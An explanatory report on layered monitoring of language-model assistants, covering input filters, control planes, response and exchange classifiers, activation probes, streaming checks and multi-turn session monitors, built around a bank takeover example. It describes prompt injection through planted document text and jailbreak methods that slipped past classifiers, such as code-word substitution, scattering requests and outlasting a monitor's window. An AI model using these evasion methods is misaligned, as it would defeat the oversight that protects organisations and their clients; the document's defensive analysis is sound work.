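# Context-aware control planes for language models in organisations: monitoring beyond the input filter

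## What does an input filter see, and what does a control plane add?

Organisations that deploy language models usually put automatic checks around them. The first is often an input filter, which scores a single incoming message and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. A control plane is the part of a system that decides what people and programs may do, separate from the part that carries the traffic and does the work. It can base those decisions on facts that no single message contains.

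### The parts of an assistant

A language model takes in text and continues it by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. It has no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, so everything it works from has to be in its context window, the text it receives on that call. The window normally holds a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant), the conversation so far, and often documents that a search program has fetched because they look relevant. This fetching, called retrieval, lets an assistant answer questions about files its model was not trained on.

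To open a file or send an email, a model must write a structured request, called a tool call, for another program to do it. The software around the model, called the harness, executes the request and adds the result to the context window. An agent is a model that chooses and carries out a series of these steps to complete a task. Hugging Face separates the harness from the "scaffolding" of prompts and tool descriptions, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "harness" and "scaffold" to mean the same thing. Because the model only proposes actions and the harness carries them out, other software can intervene after the model proposes an email and before the harness sends it.

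The context window also has a weakness, which is that it mixes the operator's instructions with text from strangers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may comply, because it only predicts the next fragment of text and keeps no firm boundary between data and instructions. This is prompt injection, which is text that reaches a model through a message or document and makes it follow instructions its operator did not give. Security engineers call it indirect when the text arrives in a document, as with the CV.

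### How an input filter works

The simplest filters compare a message with a list of forbidden words or patterns. *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, guidance from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, likens filtering to a web application firewall, which inspects website traffic for known attack patterns. FINOS rates static lists as effective for well-defined targets, such as email addresses or the signatures of known malicious code, but less effective against subtle injections and private information with no fixed pattern.

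For those harder cases, organisations use a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) describes a detector that gives each prompt a risk score and a threshold that turns the score into a decision to allow or block. The filter blocks a message *x* when its score *s(x)*, which is computed from *x* alone, is at or above the threshold *t*.

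*RAISED* (2026) used Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta with 86 million parameters, as an input filter. It ran the classifier separately on each piece of text that a tool returned to an agent. The score measured safety, so a value below 0.5 counted as an injection. Before a flagged text reached the agent, the filter replaced all of it with a short notice that it had been omitted.

A false positive is a harmless case that the filter wrongly flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it lets through. Lowering *t* reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Two detectors in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), both built on the same base model, sit near opposite ends of this trade-off, and neither would be practical for a bank. ProtectAI's detector wrongly flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught just 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks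 but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

A filter that does well on one kind of text may do badly on another. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), ProtectAI's detector flagged only 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails. But it flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, which was enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. A detector from Horizon-Labs flagged none of the same outputs, and Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models flagged 0.6% and 0.0%. So filtering does not inherently cause this many false alarms, but an organisation cannot predict from a trial on its email whether a particular filter will raise them on tool outputs.

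Filters raise some false alarms because harmless prompts can contain words typical of injections. The NotInject test set consists of such prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite filter wrongly flagged 1.77% of those with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, while the paper's own filter flagged none. Akinrele and Gowda found that no detector was best in every setting they tested. They also point out that harmless prompts often make up most of real traffic, so even a modest false positive rate can make a filter unusable.

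Input filters are still useful. They run before the model does and need nothing from the organisation's other systems. They may be enough when the message alone is sufficient to identify a problem. For example, a customer's account number in a query to an externally hosted model is a problem no matter who typed it, and FINOS recommends catching it at the input stage. David C is more sceptical about blocking known bad phrases as a defence against injection, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

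### The Orion request

Suppose an analyst at a bank types to an assistant, "Summarise the Orion file and send it to Dana." Orion is the bank's code name for a client's planned takeover of another company, and the file is a folder of documents. The assistant can search the bank's files and send email. The wording doesn't resemble an attack, so a competent filter would give it a low score. Whether the bank should let the request go ahead depends on five facts that are not in the sentence.

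| Fact outside the message | Harmless version | Serious version |
|---|---|---|
| What the summary contains | The project timetable | The price of a bid not yet public |
| What the analyst asked before | How to lay out a briefing note | Which Orion documents are restricted, and how the bank checks outgoing mail |
| Whether she may read the file | She belongs to the Orion team | She does not, but the assistant's own account can open the folder |
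| What she is trying to do | Brief a colleague before a meeting | Pass information to someone who will trade on it |
| What the assistant will send, and to whom | One page, to Dana on the Orion team | The whole folder, to a Dana at an outside address |

The message is the same in every cell of the table, so *s(x)* is the same too. Any threshold that admits the harmless request also admits the serious one. If 10 of every 1,000 such requests were serious, the filter could allow them all and miss the 10, or block them all and stop 990 people from doing their jobs. More training data would not help, because the filter already interprets the message correctly and the information it lacks is not in the message.

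Some of these facts can be established with more certainty than others. The bank keeps a record of who may open the folder. The address becomes visible as soon as the model writes the tool call for the email. A monitor can at best estimate the analyst's purpose. The significance of each fact also depends on the others. The bid price in the summary is alarming if Dana has left for a competitor, but unremarkable if she works on the bid. A system that checked each fact separately and blocked the request whenever one looked worrying would therefore stop a good deal of ordinary work on the takeover.

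The analyst might also be innocent, but someone else could have planted an instruction in one of the Orion documents for the assistant to copy its summary to another address. A filter on her message cannot detect that instruction. A filter on retrieved documents might, but if it fails, the extra address still appears in the email that the assistant proposes to send.

Practitioners describe this gap in much the same terms. In an article on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Parwani (2026), in *From Guardrails to Governance*, argues that guardrails (filters on prompts and responses) evaluate language and were never built to govern operations. He wants a control layer that intercepts each tool call before it runs and checks it against central policy:

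- whether this agent may use this system;
- whether it may perform this operation;
- whether the values in the request fall within approved bounds;
- whether the circumstances at that moment permit it.

Parwani heads a product team in AI security and offers no measurements, so his article describes the design but does not show that it works. Sources with less commercial interest recommend similar measures, though. FINOS advises filtering information at each boundary it crosses, including model responses and documents loaded for retrieval. It also warns that a system prompt is not a robust control, because attackers can often get round it. FINOS's *Model-interaction zero-trust guardrails* adds authentication and authorisation for every request to a model. David C puts most weight on fixed limits on what the system can do that don't rely on a model, assuming that some injections will always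 get through.

### What "control plane" means

The term "control plane" comes from networking. IEEE's *Control Plane* describes it as the layer that works out how packets of data should travel, and the data plane as the layer that moves them.

Telephone networks became more secure when they separated commands from voices. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that in the 1960s anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free, because commands to the switch travelled along the same path as the voices. AT&T changed the tones and tried to keep them secret, but the weakness remained until the 1980s, when a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the commands to a separate channel. Schneier sees the same flaw in language models but doubts that the same fix is possible, since a model's usefulness depends on the text it reads changing what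 it does. If he is right, commands and data cannot be separated inside the model, so a control plane has to sit outside it and govern what reaches the model and what the harness does with the output.

The standard account of how such a structure makes decisions is older than today's assistants. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, wrote it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as guidance on network security. "Zero trust" means that no request earns trust merely by coming from inside the organisation's network. Two components matter most:

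- **Policy engine:** the component that applies an organisation's rules to a request or proposed action and returns a decision. In the NIST design it grants, denies or revokes access, and it logs the decision.
- **Enforcement point:** the place in the system that holds a request or action until a decision arrives and then carries the decision out. In the NIST design it opens, monitors and closes the connection between the person or program that asks and the resource.

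A third component, the policy administrator, passes the engine's decisions to the enforcement points. Some products merge it with the engine. These components communicate over a control plane that ordinary applications cannot reach directly, and only the enforcement points also connect to the data plane.

Rose and colleagues designed their scheme for people and devices accessing resources such as databases and printers, so applying it to an assistant is an analogy, but it fits the Orion request well enough. The model writes a tool call for an email. An enforcement point holds the call and sends the policy engine the analyst's identity, the source of the summary and Dana's address. The engine returns a decision, and the enforcement point releases or blocks the email. If the engine is ordinary software with fixed rules, a planted sentence in the Orion file cannot change those rules, even if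 it has misled the model.

In the NIST guidance, Rose and colleagues distinguish a singular evaluation, which treats each request by itself, from a contextual one, which takes the requester's recent history into account. Their example is a member of a human-resources department who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. Each request is within her role, so a singular evaluation would approve them all, but a contextual evaluation can raise an alert when the day's count passes 100. An input filter is a singular evaluation based on very little information, usually without even the identity of the person asking. Contextual evaluation is slower, and it requires the policy engine to keep some record of everyone's behaviour, which costs money and raises questions of privacy.

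A check's position also limits what it can do. Rose and colleagues compare an enforcement point to airport security, where everyone past the checkpoint is trusted equally and the checkpoint can't control what happens at the gate. Similarly, an input filter checks what comes in, so it can't stop the Orion email, which goes out by another route.

Vendors use "control plane" more loosely. Microsoft (2025) introduced its Agent 365 product as "the control plane for AI agents", with five capabilities. These were a registry of agents, access control, visualisation, interoperability and security. At the product's general release, Microsoft (2026) stressed the discovery of agents that staff had installed without telling anyone. Cloud Security Alliance's draft paper *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* applies the term more broadly still, to the full set of control surfaces through which an agent's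 owner keeps authority over it. An inventory is useful because a bank cannot govern an assistant it does not know about. A registry entry does not determine whether the Orion summary goes to Dana, but access rules and blocking at the moment of action can. Microsoft's product includes some of both, so a buyer has to check whether each feature can block an action and what evidence it uses to do so.

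## How is a response checked before it is used?

Once the model has written the Orion summary, a check on the response can search it for the bid price, provided the check runs before anyone reads the summary or another program acts on it. Anthropic has published detailed measurements of such checks. Its classifiers screen for help with weapons rather than for company secrets, but a bank could use the same designs.

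### Three designs

An output classifier scores only the response. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, paired one with an input filter to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. After every token (the fragment of text that a model adds at each step), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete response is to be harmful. The system stops the response if that estimate passes a threshold.

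Sharma and colleagues tested what each part contributed, using prompts from people Anthropic had paid to find jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safeguards. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against the model's safety training alone. Adding the input filter cut that to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%, so the classifier stopped most of the attacks that got past the filter. However, the prototype was not fit for deployment because it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

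An output classifier has trouble with a response whose meaning depends on the request. If the analyst tells the assistant to call the bid price "the room number", the answer "the room number is 412" looks harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers could beat Anthropic's earlier system with substitutions of this kind. Others got a forbidden request past the input filter by scattering it through a long innocent text. Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49% under another. The gap between those results suggests that a persistent attacker might find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

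Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which evaluates a response together with the input that produced it. It scores the request first, then scores the response in batches as the model writes. It can also use earlier turns of the conversation. Anthropic's existing input classifier did this job without special training.

A probe works differently, because it does not reread the text at all. As a model processes each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the software normally discards. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise harmful content from those numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

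*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are the learned values, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

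Training a probe to score unfinished text is difficult because each training label describes a whole exchange. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one share the same harmless opening, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not raise an alarm. During training, they also gave most weight to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest. This penalised confident false alarms heavily but let the probe score a harmless opening as harmless without penalty.

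Only someone who runs the model can use a probe. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that a probe needs access to the model's internal states and is tied to one particular model. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually receives only text, so it can run its own output or exchange classifier but depends on the provider for a probe.

### Does reading the request help?

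Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack the older pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier. They counted a high-risk finding when one attack method produced answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the chats in a public collection, so that neither could do better by refusing more. The table also includes two later systems, which combine exchange classification with screening that takes less compute.

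| System | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

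The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the older system's, but it is based on only two findings. The 95% interval for a count of two is about 0.2 to 7.2, or 0.001 to 0.032 findings per thousand queries, and the older system's rate is well inside that range. At the older rate, we would expect about four findings in 226,000 queries, and would see two or fewer by chance about one time in five.

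The older system also guarded a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference mattered much, because earlier work had found that the classifiers largely determine how well a guarded model resists attack.

The later systems provide somewhat stronger evidence. The three systems that read the request alongside the response had 8 findings in 993,000 queries combined, whereas the older rate would predict about 19. This difference is harder to attribute to luck, although Anthropic had by then replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards. Specialists outside the paid programme still found jailbreaks that worked across the questions on the two-stage system, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

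The refusal figures need a similar correction. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of queries that the final system flagged during a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which its verdicts did not take effect. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older system on live traffic, where it refused 0.073%. By that closer comparison, the final system refuses about a third less than the older one, and slightly more than the two intermediate systems.

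### Cutting the cost with a cascade

The older classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, and the exchange classifier used 50% more than they did. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier can escalate an exchange but can't refuse it, so its false alarms use some extra compute but don't annoy the user.

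Suppose the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange. The first stage costs about a third of that and passes on about a tenth of the traffic, so the average cost per exchange is:

- first stage: 1/3 ≈ 0.333
- second stage: 1/10 × 1 = 0.100
- total: 0.433

The first stage therefore accounts for 0.333/0.433, or about 77%, of the cascade's cost. The whole cascade costs less than half as much as sending every exchange to the second stage. Sending no exchanges to the second stage would cut the cascade's cost by only a further 23%, so the next big saving had to come from the first stage, which handles all the traffic.

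The final system uses a probe for that stage. The probe needs almost no computing and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of 0.433, consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that the complete system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines both scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the second classifier's at 45%. This works better than either score alone because the two make rather different mistakes. However, the second classifier never receives exchanges that the probe fails to escalate, so combining scores cannot correct those misses. An organisation that builds a cascade should therefore set the first stage's threshold low and measure what that stage misses.

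*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Google. The probes check only what users send to the model, looking for requests for help with cyberattacks. Google's cascade has two thresholds, whereas Anthropic's has one. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and refers the rest to a language model. Referring about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide.

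In Google's tests, a linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because the harmless text lowered the average. A probe that took the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens missed only 3%. This matters for a bank because its assistant may read a whole folder of documents before it writes one page.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal state. Google's results give some reason to doubt this. The probe that Kramár and colleagues at Google selected missed 42% of the harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text itself, missed 21%. The comparison with Anthropic's probe is indirect, since Google's used one layer of the model and Anthropic's used all of them.

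### Checking while the model writes

Most assistants stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. Kavumba and colleagues point out that holding a response back until a check is complete makes the user wait, while displaying it first means the user may read something the check would have blocked.

A short buffer avoids most of the problem. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, check a response in these steps:

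1. The model writes a sentence into a buffer that the user cannot see.
2. A classifier scores the request together with everything the model has written so far.
3. Meanwhile, the model writes the next sentence into the buffer.
4. If the score is acceptable, the system displays the checked sentence. If not, it stops the model and withholds the text it has not yet displayed.
5. The cycle repeats until the model finishes, and the last sentence waits for a final check.

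Step 3 saves the time. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, the average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks of ten, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, a check delays the reader only when it takes longer than writing the next chunk. A model that produces 160 tokens a second needs 62.5 milliseconds to write a chunk, so all the checks except the last finish in time and the added delay is 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes chunks faster than the classifier can check them, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

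Holding back the whole response and checking it once also adds 36 milliseconds of computing time, but the reader sees nothing until the model has finished, which takes about four seconds at 40 tokens a second. The buffer can release its first chunk after about 0.3 seconds.

This faster check is less accurate because each verdict rests on an unfinished text. According to *FreoStream* (2026), guards block harmless text on sensitive subjects and miss some attacks because they cannot see the rest of the response. In the comparison by Kavumba and colleagues, the classifier Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 83.6 out of 100 when it read complete responses, and its streaming version scored 80.4. Both missed cases and false alarms lower F1.

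Kavumba and colleagues recovered part of the difference by training a classifier to forecast harm. They had four models write four continuations of each partial response, averaged the harm scores of the results, and trained the classifier to predict that average. The classifier could therefore react to an opening that usually leads to a harmful response. It scored 81.9, better than the other streaming classifier but below the score for complete responses.

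Repeated checks also give a safe response more chances to be wrongly flagged. Yu and colleagues found that their classifier wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of safe responses at some point across five test sets, with rates ranging from about 4.5% to 15.2%. Those sets contain many sensitive subjects, so the rate in ordinary office work could be quite different. The classifier caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, but if it flags a response only at the second sentence, the reader may already have received the first.

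Commercial products offer these choices as settings. *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. Longer intervals mean fewer checks, but the text arrives in larger pieces. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* also describes an asynchronous mode, which displays text immediately and checks it in the background. This adds no delay, but inappropriate text can appear before the check finishes, and the mode cannot mask sensitive information.

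Kong makes gateways, which are servers that inspect and control traffic to and from a model. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, its connection to Amazon's checks covers only the input unless an administrator changes the setting. A bank that installed it without changing this setting could have no check on responses.

An accurate classifier helps only if the software stops flagged text in time. In the trial by Sharma and colleagues, one attacker seemed to have defeated the whole defence because a programming error released up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the response. An organisation should test the stopping mechanism as well as the classifier.

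The bank has no reason to accept the lower accuracy of streaming for the Orion email. Dana gains nothing from seeing the summary a sentence at a time, so the bank can hold all of it and check it once. The same applies to any output that goes to another program. Streaming makes sense mainly for a person reading in a chat window.

### What an organisation has to add

None of the classifiers above would stop the Orion summary. Anthropic's screen for weapons and Google's for cyberattacks, but the summary is about a takeover bid. A bank could write its own constitution and train a classifier on it, since Sharma and colleagues designed the method to generate new training examples from new rules. But general rules would not include which price is secret this week, or that Dana left the team on Friday, so the bank needs checks that draw on its own records.

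One check detects and redacts sensitive data. AWS sells a service that looks for names, addresses, telephone numbers and similar details in both inputs and outputs, and customers can add their own patterns. The service can reject the text or mask the details by replacing each with a tag such as NAME-1. Masking is often better for a summary, because a project timetable is still useful without the client's telephone number.

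Redaction is awkward to combine with streaming because an account number can begin in one chunk and end in the next. The software has to buffer enough text to recognise the whole number before it displays any part. The *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* for Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, handles the simpler case of removing passages marked as internal. A site whose model writes very long internal passages has to enlarge the buffer.

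The bid price has no fixed form for a pattern to match. The summary might give it as "412p", "just over four pounds" or "a third above Friday's close", and a pattern that caught all three would also catch a lot of ordinary financial writing. It is safer to label the source. If the bank marks the Orion folder as restricted, the system can treat any summary of it as restricted, however the model words it.

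The bank can also act before the model reads the documents. AWS warns that an assistant which retrieves unredacted files may disclose their contents to unauthorised people. It suggests either redacting the files before they enter the search system or limiting what the assistant retrieves according to the user's role. Redacting the stored files protects against every later mistake, but it would make the assistant useless to the Orion team, who need the price. Limiting retrieval by role keeps the price available to them.

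Neither remedy accounts for who will receive the response. Role limits apply to the analyst who asks, but the email goes to Dana. The system therefore has to compare the recipient's permissions with the labels on the documents behind the summary. If Dana belongs to the Orion team, the email can be sent. If the address is outside the bank, the system should block the email or ask someone to approve it, even though the analyst was allowed to read all of it. The check has to happen when the assistant proposes the email, because the same summary may be harmless in the analyst's chat window.

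Output that another program will use needs a different kind of check, because the danger lies in what that program does with it. HKU SPACE's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* recommends filters that detect and block unsafe patterns in code as coding assistants write it. Filters of this kind still classify text, and for many uses stricter methods exist:

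- **Database queries:** a parser, which breaks a query into its grammatical parts, can confirm that the query only reads data and only from permitted tables. The database account should have no wider rights than that, in case the parser makes a mistake.
- **Markup:** a web browser treats some text as instructions to load an image or open a link, and the address it contacts can carry confidential data out of the organisation. The application can display the response as plain text, or remove every link and image whose address is not on an approved list.
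- **Code:** the organisation can scan it for known faults and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to confidential files or the outside network.

These methods apply fixed rules to the form of the output, so they don't depend on recognising harmful meaning. But the rules cannot determine whether a permitted query is appropriate. For example, a request to read every client's balance may be valid even if this analyst should not run it.

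## How does the conversation so far change the verdict?

Before asking for the Orion summary, the analyst may have asked which documents are restricted and how the bank checks outgoing mail. Neither question breaks a rule, and a careful new employee might well ask both. But they look more suspicious when the next request is to send the file to someone. A monitor can detect this pattern only if it also checks earlier turns, where a turn is one message from the user and the model's response.

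### When every turn passes

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the problem formally. Here *g* is an ordinary filter's score for a single turn, and τ is its threshold. Risk has accumulated over a session if:

- the session as a whole breaks a rule;
- every turn passes, so the highest *g* is below τ;
- a second score, *G*, which also uses the earlier turns, reaches its own threshold θ at some turn.

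Taken literally, the third condition is very weak, because a *G* that flagged every session would meet it. It makes sense only if *G* also stays below θ on harmless sessions. The definition also depends on the filter, so a session no longer counts as accumulated risk if a better filter catches it at one of its turns.

Such sessions arise in several ways. A user may split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, keep rephrasing a refused request until the model complies, or collect minor facts that together reveal a secret. The subject may also drift, or text planted early in the conversation may mislead the model later.

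One remedy is to keep the turn-level filter, make it stricter, and flag the whole conversation if any turn fails. This produces many false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, of harmless 30-turn conversations.

Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, tested detectors on 2,400 conversations, giving each detector either the turns joined together or one turn at a time. Scoring single turns raised the false positive rate of every detector they tested both ways. For the smallest version of their own detector, false positives rose from 59.3% to 86.2%, while missed attacks fell from 23.2% to 11.7%. For OpenAI's moderation service, false positives rose from 6.2% to 23.9% and missed attacks fell from 88.6% to 70.9%. The comparison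 is slightly imperfect because their own detector accepts only 512 tokens, so they cut the longer conversations.

### Reread, use a window, or keep a state

A monitor can reread the full transcript after every turn without losing any information, but the computation grows quickly because a standard language model compares every token with every other. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, give the example of 24 turns of 256 tokens each. Reading all 6,144 tokens once takes 6,144², or about 38 million, comparisons in each layer of the model, while encoding the 24 turns separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million. Rereading the transcript from scratch after each turn takes about 321 million comparisons per layer in total, although some models can store and reuse earlier work.

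A window limits the amount of text to process by keeping only the last few turns. But a user can ask something, chat about something unrelated until that question falls outside the window, and then make the request that matters.

The remaining option is a session state, a compact record of what has happened so far. The monitor updates the record after each turn and doesn't need to keep the conversation's text. The computation per turn can stay roughly constant, but the monitor can use only what its designers chose to record.

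Hu and colleagues at the security vendor Zscaler compared several of these approaches on 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them jailbreaks. Their own detector condenses each turn into a summary of 768 numbers. A second network then compares the summaries and can also use the encoded words of any turn.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
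| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, flagged by two of three analyses | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, flagged by any of three analyses | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Trained detector, turn summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Trained detector, turn summaries compared | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Trained detector, summaries compared and words consulted | 92.1% | 2.8% |

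Giving Llama the whole conversation helped it catch only slightly more attacks at a similar false positive rate. The prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra history, but it suggests that more history is of little use to a model that has not learned what to look for. The last three rows compare the designs more directly because they share the same turn encoder. Averaging the summaries misses many attacks because it loses the order of events. Comparing summaries without using the words themselves catches nearly as many attacks as the full detector but flags almost twice as many harmless people, possibly because the summaries leave out details that would clear them.

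But the trained detector had an advantage over the general models. Hu and colleagues trained it on 98,626 conversations, and drew harmless examples for training and testing from some of the same public collections. They removed duplicates, but the general models had no such training. The detector's own window is limited to the latest 24 turns, though the median test conversation had only eight.

### Drift, disclosure and refusals

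Mishra and colleagues propose a session state built from three signals, each of which someone reviewing an alarm can inspect.

**Drift** measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic. The monitor turns the opening request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. After each turn it does the same with a summary of the conversation:

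*S*₁ = 1 − cos(*e*₀, *e*ₜ)

Here *e*₀ is the opening embedding and *e*ₜ is the current one. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. *S*₁ can reach 2, so the monitor halves it. If the cosine is 0.6, *S*₁ is 0.4 and the halved signal is 0.2.

**Disclosure** measures how much the model has revealed. A program identifies the people, organisations and other entities in each response and records which facts the model has revealed about them. A public fact has a weight of 0.05, an internal one 0.10, a confidential one 0.20 and a restricted one 0.35.

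*S*₂ = Σ *w* · *a*² ÷ Σ *w*ₘₐₓ

For each entity, *w* is the total weight of the facts disclosed, *a* is the share of its listed facts disclosed, and *w*ₘₐₓ is the weight if everything came out. Squaring *a* makes the signal climb steeply as the picture nears completion. Suppose the bank lists four facts about Orion, and the model reveals them one at a time:

| Newly disclosed fact | Total weight *w* | Share *a* | Disclosure signal *S*₂ |
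|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable (internal) | 0.10 | 1/4 | 0.008 |
| Team members (internal) | 0.20 | 2/4 | 0.067 |
| Client's name (confidential) | 0.40 | 3/4 | 0.300 |
| Bid price (restricted) | 0.75 | 4/4 | 1.000 |

If the formula's sums run over every entity mentioned so far, questions about new entities can lower the signal. Suppose that after the third row the analyst asks for the timetables of three other projects, each with the same four facts on its list. The numerator hardly changes but the denominator quadruples, so the signal falls from 0.30 to 0.08, even though the analyst still knows the client's name. Scoring each entity separately and using the highest score would avoid this.

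**Refusals** are a sign of whether the user is wearing the model down. The monitor records 1 for each response that refuses or hedges and 0 for each that doesn't, then fits a straight line to the last six turns. *S*₃ is the slope with its sign reversed, so it is positive when refusals are declining. The function σ, which also appears in the formula for probes, then converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

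refusal signal = σ(κ · *S*₃)

The constant κ sets how sharply the signal reacts. For three refusals followed by three compliant answers, *S*₃ is 0.257, and with κ = 1.6 the signal is 0.6.

The final score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × refusals

Signals of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 give a score of 0.07 + 0.225 + 0.12 = 0.415, just under the warning level of 0.45. If disclosure rises to 0.6, its contribution rises to 0.27 and the score to 0.46, so the monitor issues a warning. This can happen even if no single turn looks worse than the ones before it.

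With the same drift and refusals, the Orion conversation's combined score would be 0.325 after the client's name and 0.64 after the bid price, so it would trigger a warning only for the response that contains the price. That warning is useful only if the system holds the response until it has updated the score. The reference implementation also has a separate warning level of 0.20 for disclosure alone, which the conversation would pass one answer earlier.

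Mishra and colleagues intend the system to respond to a high score first with a warning and a request for clarification. If the risk continues, the system can ask for further authentication, restrict which documents the assistant retrieves, switch to a more cautious model, or end the session.

The evidence for the 0.45 level is weak. It comes from simulated conversations in which harmless sessions stayed below 0.09 and attacks split into fragments passed 0.45 by turn 25. But when the model never refuses, the slope is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so the refusal signal alone should add 0.10 to the score, which is more than any harmless session scored in total. The simulation seems to have calculated the signal differently, so an organisation that implemented the published formula could not rely on the 0.45 level.

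### What the tests found

The main measure in these tests is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means the detector almost always scores the harmless conversation higher.

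To test the design, Mishra and colleagues used templates to generate 1,200 eight-turn conversations, pairing harmful conversations with harmless ones on the same topics. The plain weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.598 on the 240 conversations held back for testing. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of the harmful conversations also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of attack. The weighted sum scored 0.985 on requests split into fragments and 1.000 on attempts to wear down refusals, but only 0.159 on the gradual collection of facts about a person. In that last group, the harmless conversations were about figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, so they contained many names and places that the program recognised. The harmful ones were about invented people, whose names it often missed. The disclosure signal therefore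 mostly measured how well the program recognised names. A bank could avoid some of this problem by taking weights from its own document labels, an approach Mishra and colleagues suggest but did not test.

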